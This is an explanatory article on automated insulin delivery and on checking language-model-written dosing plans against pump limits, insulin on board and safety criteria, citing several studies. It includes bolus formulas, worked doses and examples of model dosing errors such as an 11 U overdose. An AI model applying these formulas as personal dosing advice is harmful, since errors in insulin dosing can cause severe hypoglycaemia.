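# Checking Language-Model Plans for Automated Insulin Delivery and Other Closed-Loop Medical Devices

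## How automated insulin delivery works and where a language model enters

Automated insulin delivery (AID), also known as an artificial pancreas, treats type 1 diabetes by using a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump to keep blood glucose in a healthy range. The person wearing the system still makes some decisions, such as how much insulin to take for a meal, what to change before exercise and when to adjust a setting. In recent years, researchers have tried handing some of these decisions to large language models, which are programs trained on text that answer written requests with text. Such a model can write a day's plan of meals, doses and settings in seconds. Separate checks outside the language model are needed to determine whether the device can carry out the plan and whether the person would be safe if it did. The experiments so far have used simulated patients,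 invented prompts or stored records.

### The disease and the device

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells of the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood and into the tissues. Without insulin, glucose climbs and the blood can turn dangerously acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis. People with the disease therefore take insulin for life, by injection or by pump. Too much insulin is the more immediate danger because it can lower glucose too far. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is hypoglycaemia, which can cause unconsciousness or death when severe, while moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years.

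An AID system partly replaces the body's lost control of glucose. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin, reports glucose about every five minutes. An algorithm on the pump or a phone uses those readings to calculate an insulin dose, which the pump delivers under the skin. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 University of Cambridge review by Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, lists six clinically approved systems, which adjust delivery every 5 to 10 minutes. Omnipod 5 uses model predictive control. Every five minutes, it forecasts glucose over the next hour and gives small doses to keep the forecast near a target. The MiniMed 780G instead uses a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has stayed away and how fast it is changing, and accounts for insulin already given.

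Clinicians judge the result mainly by time in range, the percentage of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range, the percentage spent below 70. In the trials that Royston and colleagues reviewed, AID raised time in range by an average of 7 to 15 percentage points without a significant rise in hypoglycaemia. In records from more than 100,000 users of the 780G, mean time in range was 72% and time below range was 2%, which leaves about six hours a day above 180 mg/dL.

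Automated insulin delivery is difficult partly because insulin acts slowly when delivered under the skin. A dose lowers glucose for several hours, and nobody can remove it, but the pump can stop adding more and the person can eat sugar. If someone whose background rate is 1 unit per hour has received 1.5 units too many, the pump must deliver nothing for an hour and a half to make up the difference, and that pause affects glucose as slowly as any other change in insulin.

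The sensor adds its own delay because it measures glucose in the fluid beneath the skin, which lags behind glucose in the blood. Its readings are noisy and sometimes missing, and lying on the sensor can distort them. A single reading is therefore an unreliable measure of the body's state. For this reason, *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) gives the controller an hour of history, consisting of twelve five-minute steps of glucose, delivered insulin and any announced meals.

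### One meal dose, worked through

Basal insulin is the steady background delivery that the body needs even without food. A bolus is a single larger dose, taken for a meal or to bring down a high reading. To work one out, a person needs two personal numbers. The carbohydrate ratio (CR) is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) is how far one unit lowers glucose, in mg/dL. The calculation also needs insulin on board (IOB), the insulin already delivered that has not yet acted. Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Personalized open world plan generation for safety-critical human centered autonomous systems*, give the usual formulas:

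meal bolus = carbohydrate ÷ CR − IOB

correction bolus = (current glucose − target) ÷ ISF − IOB

For example, a person with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit and a sensitivity factor of 40 mg/dL per unit is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Their sensor reads 190 mg/dL, and their target is 110 mg/dL. The meal dose is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units, and the correction for the high reading is (190 − 110) ÷ 40 = 2 units. They also took 3 units two hours ago. Simple bolus calculators assume that the insulin still active from a dose falls to zero in a straight line over a fixed action time. With an action time of four hours, half of the earlier dose, 1.5 units, is still on board.

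The dose is then 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5 units. Insulin on board is subtracted only once, although it appears in both formulas, because each formula describes a bolus taken alone. Leaving it out gives 8 units. By the same arithmetic, the extra 1.5 units would lower glucose by a further 60 mg/dL, to about 50 instead of 110. Clinicians call this stacking. The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are uncertain. The carbohydrate figure is a guess at what is on the plate, and *CPS-LLM* (Banerjee, Maity and colleagues, 2024) describes the straight-line estimate of insulin on board as rough and often inaccurate.

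### Why most systems are still hybrid

All six approved systems in the Cambridge review are hybrid closed loops. The algorithm adjusts insulin in the background, but the person still has to announce meals and, on most systems, enter the carbohydrate and take a bolus. These steps are needed because a meal can raise glucose faster than the controller can lower it if it responds only after the sensor shows the rise. A bolus at or before the meal lets the insulin start working sooner.

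Exercise creates the opposite problem. Working muscle draws glucose out of the blood while earlier insulin continues to act, and the pump can't undo either effect. Banerjee and Gupta describe how users prepare by changing the glucose target and eating a snack with about 7 g of carbohydrate half an hour beforehand. Afterwards, users watch for low glucose if the exercise was aerobic and high glucose if it was interval training. Brynn Marks of Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes research charity, says users also announce sleep, in HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026).

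By late 2026 hybrid systems were the standard treatment. In its 2026 guidelines, the American Diabetes Association calls AID "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*. The hardware is changing quickly. In June MiniMed began selling its first app-controlled pump, the MiniMed Flex, in the United States (MiniMed, 2026). In November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the MiniMed Fit, a tubeless pump worn for up to seven days (MiniMed, 2026).

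Users of smaller pumps still have to announce meals and activity. A roadmap that Marks and colleagues published in October 2026 sets removing this requirement as the next goal. Under the roadmap, a "fully closed-loop" system must perform without mandatory meal or activity announcements, Isaacs (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue*. By then, one candidate algorithm had been through a first trial in 24 adults, with announcements optional, according to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*.

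### What a plan consists of

Banerjee and colleagues write the insulin that enters the body at any moment as a sum:

u = π(X, s) + u_ex

Here X is the state of the body, including the insulin still acting in it, and s is the device's settings, such as the target glucose. The controller, π, is a rule that turns state and settings into an amount of insulin. The external input, u_ex, is whatever the person adds by hand. On a hybrid system, the lunch bolus is u_ex, and the pump's small adjustments through the afternoon come from π.

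A plan, in this notation, is a timed list of external inputs and setting changes. It leaves π alone. Banerjee and colleagues treat the controller as a black box that has already passed its safety certification and whose software they cannot inspect. Banerjee and Gupta give an example of a day's plan, which looks like this when sorted by type of entry:

| Time | Entry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 6 am | Target 110 mg/dL; sensitivity factor 50; carbohydrate ratio 15 | Settings (s) |
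| 8:30 am | Breakfast, 20 g carbohydrate, 1 unit | Food and added insulin (u_ex) |
| After breakfast | If the sensor reads above 180, take a correction bolus | Conditional u_ex |
| 1 pm | Lunch, 40 g, bolus from the meal formula | Food and u_ex |
| After lunch | If the sensor reads above 210, take a correction bolus | Conditional u_ex |
| 6 pm | Dinner, 30 g, bolus from the meal formula | Food and u_ex |
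| 10 pm | Target 90 mg/dL | Setting (s) |

This plan met the safety criterion of less than 4% of the day (about 58 minutes) below 70 mg/dL on one virtual patient, a set of simulator parameters that represents a person. Some of its doses depend on readings taken after the plan is written. The plan also includes food, whose carbohydrate reaches the blood through the gut. The equation above covers only insulin, so a full model of the body needs a separate term for meals.

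If a meal dose is wrong, the pump's maximum bolus limits its size, and the controller can partly compensate over the next few hours. A wrong setting stays in force until it is changed. *Bolt AI into your loop*, a Diabettech essay by an experienced user of open-source AID systems, gives the example of the sensitivity factor. Changing it alters every later automated correction, including those made while the person is asleep.

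Adding up the doses in a plan is a poor test of it because the controller reacts to what the person adds. After a large manual bolus, it usually cuts its own delivery by an amount that depends on the algorithm and its settings. Those settings vary between devices. Tandem's Control-IQ relies on programmed basal rates and sensitivity factors, and it does not learn from experience. With the iLet, another approved system, the user enters each meal as one of three sizes and does not need to count carbohydrates. The same written plan can therefore lead to different insulin totals on different pumps.

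The person has two roles, which Banerjee and Gupta call "human in the loop" and "human in the plant". The person is in the loop as an operator who watches the readings, adds doses and changes settings. The person is also in the plant, the engineering term for the system being controlled, because the insulin acts on their body. Exercise changes the body's response for hours, and pregnancy changes it for months.

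The user of an automated insulin delivery system both operates it and is the patient it treats. Safety testing before release handles this by assuming an average user whose inputs and physiology follow a known distribution. A user who differs from that average is running an untested plan. Severe hypoglycaemia can also leave the user unable to operate the system when they need to correct it.

### Four places for a language model

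The smallest role for a language model is adviser. It answers a question, and its advice affects the pump only if a person decides to enter a dose or setting by hand. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, study this case with invented questions from parents whose child has a high glucose reading. Other advisers are less directly involved in dosing. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, built one to explain sensor data, not to make treatment decisions.

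People already use general chatbots more freely than that. Diabettech describes users of open-source systems asking chatbots to count carbohydrate from photographs and to tune pump settings. In *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, written for a British diabetes technology network in January 2026, Street accepts using them for first estimates of carbohydrate and for help finding patterns in glucose data, but warns that general-purpose models cannot safely recommend insulin doses.

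When used to write plans, the language model generates the whole timed list of u_ex and s, while the certified controller keeps running underneath. Banerjee and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2024, and Banerjee and Gupta developed it further. Both designs test the plan in a simulation of the patient before anyone carries it out.

A slow supervisor makes its decisions one at a time through the day. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in a simulator. Every hour by default, a language model chose doses, carbohydrate and device actions. Between those decisions, a conventional closed-loop controller made frequent adjustments to the basal rate. In the equation, the model supplies u_ex and can change s, and no person has to retype its decisions.

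The language model can also act as the controller, replacing π. Sarkar trained two small models to imitate a conventional learned controller. Each receives a text description of recent glucose, its trend and the insulin on board, and writes a dose with a reason. A fixed program between the model and the pump can then reduce or cancel the dose. Li and colleagues also used a language model as the controller in their main experiment. There was no automatic controller beneath it, so between its decisions the simulated pump continued with its current instructions.

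### Why anyone wants one there

A language model is attractive mainly because it can use information that the sensor does not carry. Conventional controllers work from glucose readings, insulin records, carbohydrate estimates and settings. Li and colleagues argue that these controllers can use information about a changed meal plan, recovery from an illness or a faulty device only if it fits one of those inputs. In one of their simulated scenarios, a person takes insulin ahead of a meal, the meal is cancelled, and the person then exercises. Glucose readings show the problem only once glucose has begun to fall, but the person could report the change of plans in one typed sentence as soon as it happens. Unusual events also overlap, and a designer cannot write a rule for every combination.

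Another reason is to reduce the user's work. Banerjee and Gupta measure a plan's burden by the number of entries the person has to carry out, and look for the shortest plan that is still safe. Sarkar is concerned with trust, because conventional learned controllers output a number without explaining it, and a language model can supply an explanation. Sarkar adds that the explanation is not evidence that the dose is safe, since a model can write a fluent justification for a harmful amount.

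These reasons do not all support giving a language model control over doses. A model could translate the sentence about the cancelled lunch into fields that the existing controller accepts, such as zero grams of carbohydrate and 40 minutes of exercise, and leave the dose to π. The argument for letting the model write doses and settings depends on a stronger claim, that it can find good plans for situations nobody has prepared for. Banerjee and Gupta hypothesize that it can, because the text that language models learn from probably includes many plans for using such devices, and a model can search that knowledge quickly.

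But general knowledge may not fit a particular person. When Diabettech gave five models a week of sensor and pump data and asked for settings, all five recommended an insulin action time of four or five hours to people who were using nine or ten. In the worked example above, if the insulin on board fell in a straight line over ten hours, 2.4 units would remain from the earlier dose instead of 1.5, and the right bolus would be 5.6 units instead of 6.5.

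## Plausible plans and plans the device can execute

A plan is plausible if a reader who knows diabetes care would see nothing wrong with it. It is executable if the device can accept and carry out every command, given its state when the command arrives. It is safe if the person's glucose meets a stated criterion over a set period, such as less than 4% of a day below 70 mg/dL.

A reader judges whether a plan is plausible from the text alone. Whether the pump can execute the plan depends on the pump, its settings and what it is doing at that moment, and whether the plan is safe depends on the person's body. A plan can therefore meet any one of these criteria and fail another.

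Banerjee and colleagues drew a similar distinction in May 2024, when they presented CPS-LLM, a language model retrained to plan insulin doses. They named three problems with using language models as planners: the device may be unable to carry out the plan, the plan may harm the person, and the model lacks information about how that person's body responds. They considered the third problem the main cause of the other two. That explains unsafe plans better than infeasible ones, because a model could predict exactly how fast insulin acts in someone and still plan a dose that their pump, which delivers insulin in steps of 0.05 units, cannot give.

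They tested Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. Its answers are still good examples because readers can easily see which test each one fails.

### The 11-unit answer

Banerjee and colleagues first showed the model six solved dosing questions. Four were about ordinary meals, and their answers followed the usual meal bolus formula. The researchers then asked the model for the bolus for a 45 g meal, with a carbohydrate ratio of 5 g per unit and 2 units of insulin on board.

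The model wrote out a formula, put in the numbers and recommended 11 U:

model's answer: 45 ÷ 5 + 2 = 11 U

correct answer: 45 ÷ 5 − 2 = 7 U

The model had added the 2 U of insulin on board instead of subtracting it, so the dose was 4 U too high. Banerjee and colleagues put the excess at 2 U, but that is the excess over 9 U, the dose without any adjustment for insulin on board. The question gives no sensitivity factor. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 20 mg/dL, the extra 4 U would take it from the target of 110 mg/dL down to 30.

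The answer looks plausible to anyone who does not remember the sign in the formula. Many pumps could also execute it. At this person's ratio, a 60 g meal calls for 12 U before any subtraction, so their maximum bolus is probably above 11 U. The pump would then deliver a dose that could cause severe hypoglycaemia.

Some pumps would not accept the command. According to a July comparison of five AID systems by the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists (ADCES, 2026), in automated use, people with a MiniMed 780G cannot change the bolus that the pump suggests, and people with an iLet cannot give a manual bolus. Both systems calculate the dose from what the person enters about the meal. A false entry can still cause the same error. By the formula above, entering 65 g of carbohydrate instead of 45 g also gives 11 U, and ADCES warns 780G users against entering "fake carbs" to get more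 insulin.

Banerjee and Gupta printed almost the same exchange in 2025 and attributed the answer to a newer model, GPT o4 mini. Because the wording is so close to the 2024 answer, the exchange is weak evidence that a second model made the mistake independently.

Another of the 2024 answers fails in the opposite way, reaching the right advice through wrong arithmetic. The question was how much insulin to take with a 7 g snack eaten to avoid hypoglycaemia, with the same ratio and 3 U on board. The model wrote the sum as 7 ÷ 5 + 3, gave the result as 1.4, described that as less than 1, and advised taking no bolus. The sum is 4.4, and the formula should have had a minus sign. No bolus is the right advice because 1.4 − 3 is negative and insulin would defeat the purpose of the snack. Two of the six solved examples were 7 g snacks with an answer of 0 U, so the model may have copied them.

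Banerjee and colleagues presented this answer as physically inconsistent insulin delivery. The explanation is incoherent, but the dose is zero, which a pump can execute and which is safe on the facts given. A check on how well the explanation reads could pass the 11 U dose and reject this one.

In another test, the model received a 5 U dose and a diffusion parameter of 0.0196, which describes how insulin spreads through the body, and was asked how much insulin would remain active over time. It replaced the two numbers with 0.005055 and 1.669 and produced no usable curve.

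To fix this, they trained the model on text mixed with simulated insulin curves. A separate neural network, trained on 20,000 such curves, estimated each person's parameters. The retrained model's curves differed from the simulator's by about 6%. In tests on 218 simulated meals of 7 to 50 g, the retrained model gave the safest doses of the three methods compared. The original Llama 2 caused more hypoglycaemia than an ordinary bolus calculator.

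CPS-LLM executes a plan that passes the simulation without testing whether the pump would accept it. In 2025, Banerjee and Gupta still listed physical infeasibility as a problem, but their prompts for "feasible action" test dose arithmetic, such as the bolus for 30 g of carbohydrate at a ratio of 15. They also screened for absurd suggestions, including a meal of more than 300 g and a glucose target below 20 mg/dL, but those limits are far wider than any real pump's.

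### From a sentence to a typed command

Li and colleagues built a fuller device check into DiabetSim, the simulator they released with DiabAgent in November 2026. An interface checks every command against the pump's dose step, dose limits, minimum interval between boluses and current state. It records each refusal with a reason, and records the requested dose separately from the dose received.

Before any of these tests can run, a program has to turn the model's sentence into a typed command with an action type, an amount, a unit, a start time and, where needed, a duration. "Take a small correction after lunch" can't be converted because it gives no specific amount or start time. Even the more detailed entry in the day's plan shown earlier, "if the sensor reads above 180, take a correction bolus", doesn't specify when to check the sensor or how often the dose may repeat. The program should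 send an incomplete plan back to be completed, because if it guessed the missing parts, it would no longer be checking the plan the model wrote.

A plan must specify the right setting as well as an allowed value. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for DEKA Loop, a pump-based version of the Tidepool Loop algorithm, lists two settings that take a glucose value. The correction range, the range the algorithm steers towards, can go no lower than 87 mg/dL in normal operation. The glucose safety limit, a threshold for holding insulin back, can go as low as 67 mg/dL. A program that reads "set glucose to 75" and fills in the wrong field would produce a command that the pump accepts but that does something other than what was meant.

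A plan can also confuse units. Many countries measure glucose in mmol/L, and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so a target of 6 mmol/L is about 108 mg/dL. Checking the range of each number catches most of these errors if the range is tight enough. One of Banerjee and Gupta's test prompts describes a person with a reading of 85 mg/dL who is about to exercise and whose carbohydrate ratio is 0.36. If that means grams per unit, as their formula requires, a 7 g snack calls for 7 ÷ 0.36 = 19.4 U. That dose would be extremely dangerous, yet it is below the 20 U that they cite as the largest approved single dose. The other ratios in their work run from 5 to 25, so a range check on the ratio would have caught 0.36 before anyone calculated a dose.

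The insulin must also match the device. The FDA decision summary for Tandem's algorithm, reproduced in Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026), restricts the algorithm to U-100 insulin, which contains 100 units per millilitre. A pump delivers insulin by volume, so if someone filled it with U-200, it would deliver two units for every one shown on its screen, and software could not detect this from the command.

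### One command on five pumps

The next check, after parsing and units, is against the limits of the particular pump. Li and colleagues list these limits for the five pumps in their simulator. A temporary basal rate replaces the normal background rate for a limited time, and an extended bolus spreads a dose over a set period.

| | Combo | DASH | Dana-i | Medtrum Nano | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
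| Bolus step | 0.1 U | 0.05 U | 0.05 U | 0.05 U | 0.01 U |
| Bolus speed | 12 U/min | 1.5 U/min | 5 U/min | 1.5 U/min | 6 U/min |
| Unit for temporary basal | Percent | U/h | Percent | U/h | Percent |
| Maximum temporary basal | 500% | 30 U/h | 200% | 25 U/h | 250% |
| Duration step for temporary basal | 15 min | 30 min | 15 min | 30 min | 15 min |
| Extended bolus | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

These limits come from manufacturers' documents and from the pump drivers in AndroidAPS, an open-source AID app. A manufacturer's own app may have stricter limits.

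Suppose a plan calls for a temporary basal rate of 130% for 45 minutes. The Dana-i accepts this because it allows steps of 10% and 15 minutes. The DASH rejects it because it requires a rate in units per hour and a duration in multiples of 30 minutes. For someone with a background rate of 1 U per hour, a program could convert the rate to 1.3 U per hour, but it would still have to round the duration to 30 or 60 minutes. The pump would then deliver 0.15 U or 0.3 U of extra insulin instead of the planned 0.225 U.

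Other commands work on different sets of pumps. A rate of 300% for an hour is valid on the Combo but above the maximum on the Dana-i and the Insight. Only the Insight can deliver a bolus of exactly 2.73 U.

Rounding is usually harmless for an adult's bolus, but rounding a number down can sometimes increase the insulin delivered. If a plan halves the basal rate for 45 minutes before exercise, cutting the time to 30 minutes gives the person more insulin than planned. To avoid hypoglycaemia, a program should round towards less insulin, even when that means rounding a number up. It should also round before simulation, so that the simulated plan is the one the pump will deliver.

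The maximum dose is partly a personal setting. On DEKA Loop, for example, the person and their clinician choose a maximum bolus and a maximum basal rate. The maximum bolus has to be high enough for the person's largest ordinary meal, so it can allow an overdose at a smaller one. If someone sometimes needs 12 U, their limit must be at least 12 U, and it would not block an 11 U bolus for a meal that needs only 7 U.

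A minimum interval between boluses helps prevent repeated doses. In one of Li and colleagues' three-day simulations, the interface rejected one of the language model's 60 bolus requests because it came too soon after another. Each bolus in such a pair would pass if tested alone, so the program has to go through the plan in time order and update its record of the pump after every command.

### The pump's state and the insulin delivered

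A command within all of a pump's limits can still arrive when the pump has stopped delivery, run out of insulin or not finished the last bolus. At the speeds in the table, an 11 U bolus takes 55 seconds on the Combo and more than seven minutes on the DASH.

Whether a device can execute a plan also depends on its sensor. According to ADCES, Control-IQ returns to its programmed basal rates after 20 minutes without sensor data. If the plan relies on automatic adjustments through the afternoon, the pump is then no longer carrying it out, even though it has accepted every command. The iLet can run on fingerstick readings for up to 72 hours without a sensor, but then it stops delivering insulin until the sensor reconnects. Nobody can know in the morning, when the plan is written, whether the device will lose sensor data later, so the program has to repeat the check just before each command.

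It also has to find out what the device did after receiving a command. Tandem Diabetes Care designs its t:slim X2 pump to ignore unexpected commands from the phone app and continue as before. That protects the person, but software that assumes the pump carried out the command would record the wrong amount of insulin on board. The app shows the amount actually delivered, which is the figure to compare with the request.

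Errors can also arise between the software and the pump. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the pump driver, the program that translates commands into the pump's own messages, sends a 3 U command twice. The person would receive 6 U although the original command was correct. The paper's AID system places a small checker between the driver and the pump. The checker records each high-level command and compares the driver's messages with that command before they reach the pump. If a message has been added, changed or lost, the checker blocks further commands and the system switches to manual control. If the lost message is a cancellation, insulin is still flowing, so the checker itself first sends the cancellation to the pump.

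Venugopalan and colleagues tested this with a real DASH pump attached to a stuffed animal. They altered the driver to add, drop and change insulin commands, and the checker caught every case. It raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

Even when the pump's log matches the request, the insulin may not have reached the body. In the simulation with 60 bolus requests, the pump's infusion site was leaking, and at times only 15% of the insulin got through. The language model replaced the infusion set once, nearly 13 hours after the leak began. When the leak returned on each of the next two days, the model kept giving insulin without replacing the set again. The interface's checks would not have rejected those boluses, since each was a valid command to a working pump. The leak showed in the person's glucose, which stayed high despite repeated doses.

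On commercial systems, a language model usually cannot send commands to the pump. DEKA Loop works only with pumps and sensors that its maker has validated, and Tandem's pump pairs with one phone and rejects unrecognised connections. The user therefore has to enter the plan by hand and, without an earlier check, may discover that a command is impossible only when they are about to eat. Separate software could store the pump's limits and check the plan against them while there is still time to change it.

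### Plans with a target of 75 mg/dL

A plan can also be safe in simulation but impossible to enter into the device. Banerjee and Gupta's plans for unusual situations, which had been through a safety simulation, used an average glucose target of 75 mg/dL, with a spread of 13, compared with an average of 105 mg/dL when the same simulated system was used manually. They presented the lower target as evidence that the model could find new actions. Time below 70 mg/dL averaged 3%, within their 4% limit.

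They ran these plans with a simulated controller they describe as "similar to Control IQ". The real Control-IQ+ has no adjustable target, so a user could not set it to 75 mg/dL. According to Innolitics, it aims for 112.5 to 160 mg/dL in normal use, 112.5 to 120 in Sleep mode and 140 to 160 in Exercise mode, and the user can only switch between modes. For an automatic correction bolus, it calculates the dose for a target of 110 and delivers 60% of the result, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology*.

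Other systems do let the user choose a target, but not one that low:

| System | Targets for normal use (mg/dL) | Can the user enter 75? |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ+ | Fixed range for each mode, from 112.5 | No |
| iLet | 110, 120 or 130 | No |
| Omnipod 5 | 100 to 150 in steps of 10; lowest is 110 outside the US | No |
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 | No |
| twiist | Any range between 87 and 180 | Only for up to an hour before a meal |

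The twiist system, which uses the Tidepool Loop algorithm and a DEKA pump, comes closest. Its maker advertises its 87 mg/dL setting as the lowest of any AID system. The algorithm targets the midpoint of the chosen range, so a range of 87 to 110 mg/dL gives an effective target of about 98 mg/dL.

A separate setting applies before meals. The FDA's summary for DEKA Loop can be read as applying the floor of 87 to this setting too, but ADCES gives the setting's limits as 67 to 130 mg/dL. *Twiist in Pregnancy* (Golden, 2026) describes a patient who used a pre-meal range of 80 to 100, which supports the lower floor. A twiist user could therefore aim for 75 for up to an hour before lunch, but not all day or overnight.

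The targets averaged 75 but varied between plans. If the spread of 13 is a standard deviation and the targets followed a normal distribution, about four in five would be below twiist's minimum of 87, 97% would be below 100, and about a third would themselves be hypoglycaemic. Banerjee and Gupta's screen for absurd suggestions would have passed nearly all of them, because it flagged only targets below 20.

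The ordinary day's plan shown earlier has a milder form of the same problem. It lowers the target to 90 mg/dL at 10 pm, which only twiist could do. The 780G would also have trouble with a change at 10 pm, since it uses one target for all 24 hours. The plan also changes the sensitivity factor at 6 am. ADCES lists the target as the only setting that affects automated delivery on an Omnipod 5, so on that device the change would not alter the insulin the algorithm gives.

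Someone might replace the target of 75 with the nearest value their pump allows, which is 100 on an Omnipod 5 in the United States. With a sensitivity factor of 50, this reduces each correction bolus by 0.5 U, and the controller will usually give less background insulin as well. The change probably makes hypoglycaemia less likely and high glucose more likely. The result is a new plan, so the earlier simulation is no longer evidence about it.

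A plan can also tighten glucose control without lowering the target. In a trial of Control-IQ in 91 pregnant women, those assigned to the system used Sleep mode most of the time, and their basal rates, carbohydrate ratios and correction factors generally became more aggressive as pregnancy progressed. A language model could write such a plan, and a Control-IQ pump could carry it out. The plan would need its own safety check, because a stronger basal rate or ratio acts differently from a lower target.

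A pump's limits can change with a software update. When Banerjee and Gupta published their results in November 2025, the lowest Omnipod 5 target was 110 mg/dL. Insulet (2025) announced clearance for a 100 mg/dL setting the following month, and Fierce Biotech reported that the update reached US users in June 2026. A program that checks plans therefore needs the pump's model, software version and country.

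Some limits only trigger a warning. Tidepool Loop accepts a correction range as low as 87 but warns the user about values outside 100 to 115, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces. A person entering the plan by hand would see the warning, but a program that records only whether the pump accepted the setting would miss it. The program should pass the warning to someone who can decide whether the low target is right for the patient.

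## Checking a dose against insulin already in the body

A pump can accept a dose that is dangerous because insulin the person took earlier is still acting. An hour after a correction dose, most of the insulin has yet to act, so someone who checks their glucose sees little effect and may take another dose. To catch this stacking, a program needs to know how much insulin is still active in the body, called insulin on board (IOB). No sensor measures IOB, so the program must estimate it from the record of past doses.

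### Estimating insulin on board

The usual method multiplies each past dose by the fraction that has not yet acted and adds up the results. Devices differ in how they calculate that fraction. According to *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump*, the Omnipod DASH uses the simplest calculation, the straight-line fall described earlier.

Real insulin starts slowly, reaches a peak and then tails off. *Feature Transformation for Efficient Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* uses an exponential curve to represent this, with a peak at 65 minutes for children and 75 minutes for adults. A third method treats the insulin as passing through two compartments in turn. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* gives the equations:

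dC₁/dt = u − kC₁

dC₂/dt = k(C₁ − C₂)

IOB = C₁ + C₂

Here u is the rate of insulin delivery, C₁ and C₂ are the amounts in the two compartments, and k sets how fast insulin moves through them. For a single dose, the fraction left after time t is (1 + kt)e^(−kt), and the insulin's action peaks at time 1/k. The table compares the three methods, using a 75-minute peak for both curves. The exponential column uses the formula from OpenAPS, an open-source AID algorithm.

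| Time since dose | Straight line, 4 hours | Exponential, 6 hours | Two compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 45% | 52% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 21% | 31% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 7% | 17% |
| 6 hours | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The methods give roughly the same estimates for the first two hours and then diverge. Four hours after a 6 U dinner bolus, the straight-line method gives 0 U of insulin on board and the two-compartment model gives 1 U.

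The duration setting can matter more than the shape of the curve, because too short a setting makes the calculated dose too large. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* notes that there is no agreed standard for this setting and that many patients and clinicians enter too short a time. A program that copies the duration from the pump may therefore use a value that is too short.

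The program also has to count insulin delivered outside boluses, because an AID system can correct a high reading by raising the background rate. The Omnipod 5 therefore counts automated delivery above the person's usual basal need as insulin on board, according to *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* (Pinsker, Church and colleagues, 2022).

### Three small corrections that cause a low

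Suppose a plan calls for a 1.5 U correction every hour while the sensor reads above 150 mg/dL. The person's target is 110, and one unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. They have no food left to absorb, and their background insulin exactly meets their needs. With the two-compartment curve, the evening goes like this:

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Dose | IOB after the dose | Glucose once all the insulin has acted |
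|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pm | 220 | 1.5 U | 1.5 U | 160 |
| 9 pm | 209 | 1.5 U | 2.7 U | 100 |
| 10 pm | 180 | 1.5 U | 3.5 U | 40 |
| 11 pm | 139 | None | 2.5 U | 40 |

Each dose is smaller than the full correction for the reading at the time, which would be 2.75 U at 8 pm and 1.75 U at 10 pm. Although the plan seems to have worked at 11 pm, the remaining 2.5 U will lower glucose by almost another 100 mg/dL, taking it below 70 at about 1:15 am. A closed-loop pump would lessen the fall by cutting background insulin.

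A limit of 2.5 U per dose would allow all three corrections. The same limit on total active insulin would cut the second to 1.25 U and the third to 0.7 U, and glucose would settle at about 82 mg/dL.

A long enough minimum interval between boluses would also help. The simulated system in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a different interval for each patient. A two-hour interval would remove the 9 pm dose here and prevent the low, but it would also block insulin for a dessert eaten an hour after dinner.

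A fixed cap on active insulin, like a maximum bolus, has to leave room for the person's largest meal. If that meal takes 6 U, the cap would let through all three corrections. A better limit for corrections depends on the current reading:

most active insulin allowed = (glucose − target) ÷ ISF

At 10 pm this gives (180 − 110) ÷ 40 = 1.75 U. The person already has 2 U on board, so the program should refuse the third dose.

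Some caps on active insulin are too high to have any effect. Diabettech's *the worlds first digital endo* describes its author using about 20 U of insulin a day with a cap of 25 U on active insulin. Three of the language models in that test noticed the mismatch, but the models were less useful for choosing a replacement. Over 50 conversations about the same record, Diabettech reports, one model lowered the cap 49 times but proposed 18 different pairs of values. The person and their clinician should set the cap, and the language model should have no way to change it.

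### The right dose depends on the device's rule

Calculators also differ in which part of a dose they reduce for insulin on board. Banerjee and colleagues subtract it from the meal dose, which made 7 U the correct answer in the 11 U example, a 45 g meal with 2 U on board.

The conventional calculator that Li and colleagues used as a baseline for DiabAgent subtracts insulin on board only from the correction dose. If glucose is above target, it calculates the correction and subtracts the insulin on board, with a minimum result of zero. A person at target needs no correction, so the same meal gets 45 ÷ 5 = 9 U regardless of insulin on board.

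Written side by side, the rules are:

subtract from the whole dose: meal + correction − IOB

subtract from the correction only: meal + max(0, correction − IOB)

The two calculations give the same answer whenever the correction is at least as large as the insulin on board. In the meal example near the start, the correction was 2 U and the insulin on board was 1.5 U, so both give 6.5 U. They differ when the insulin on board exceeds the correction, which is also when stacking is a danger.

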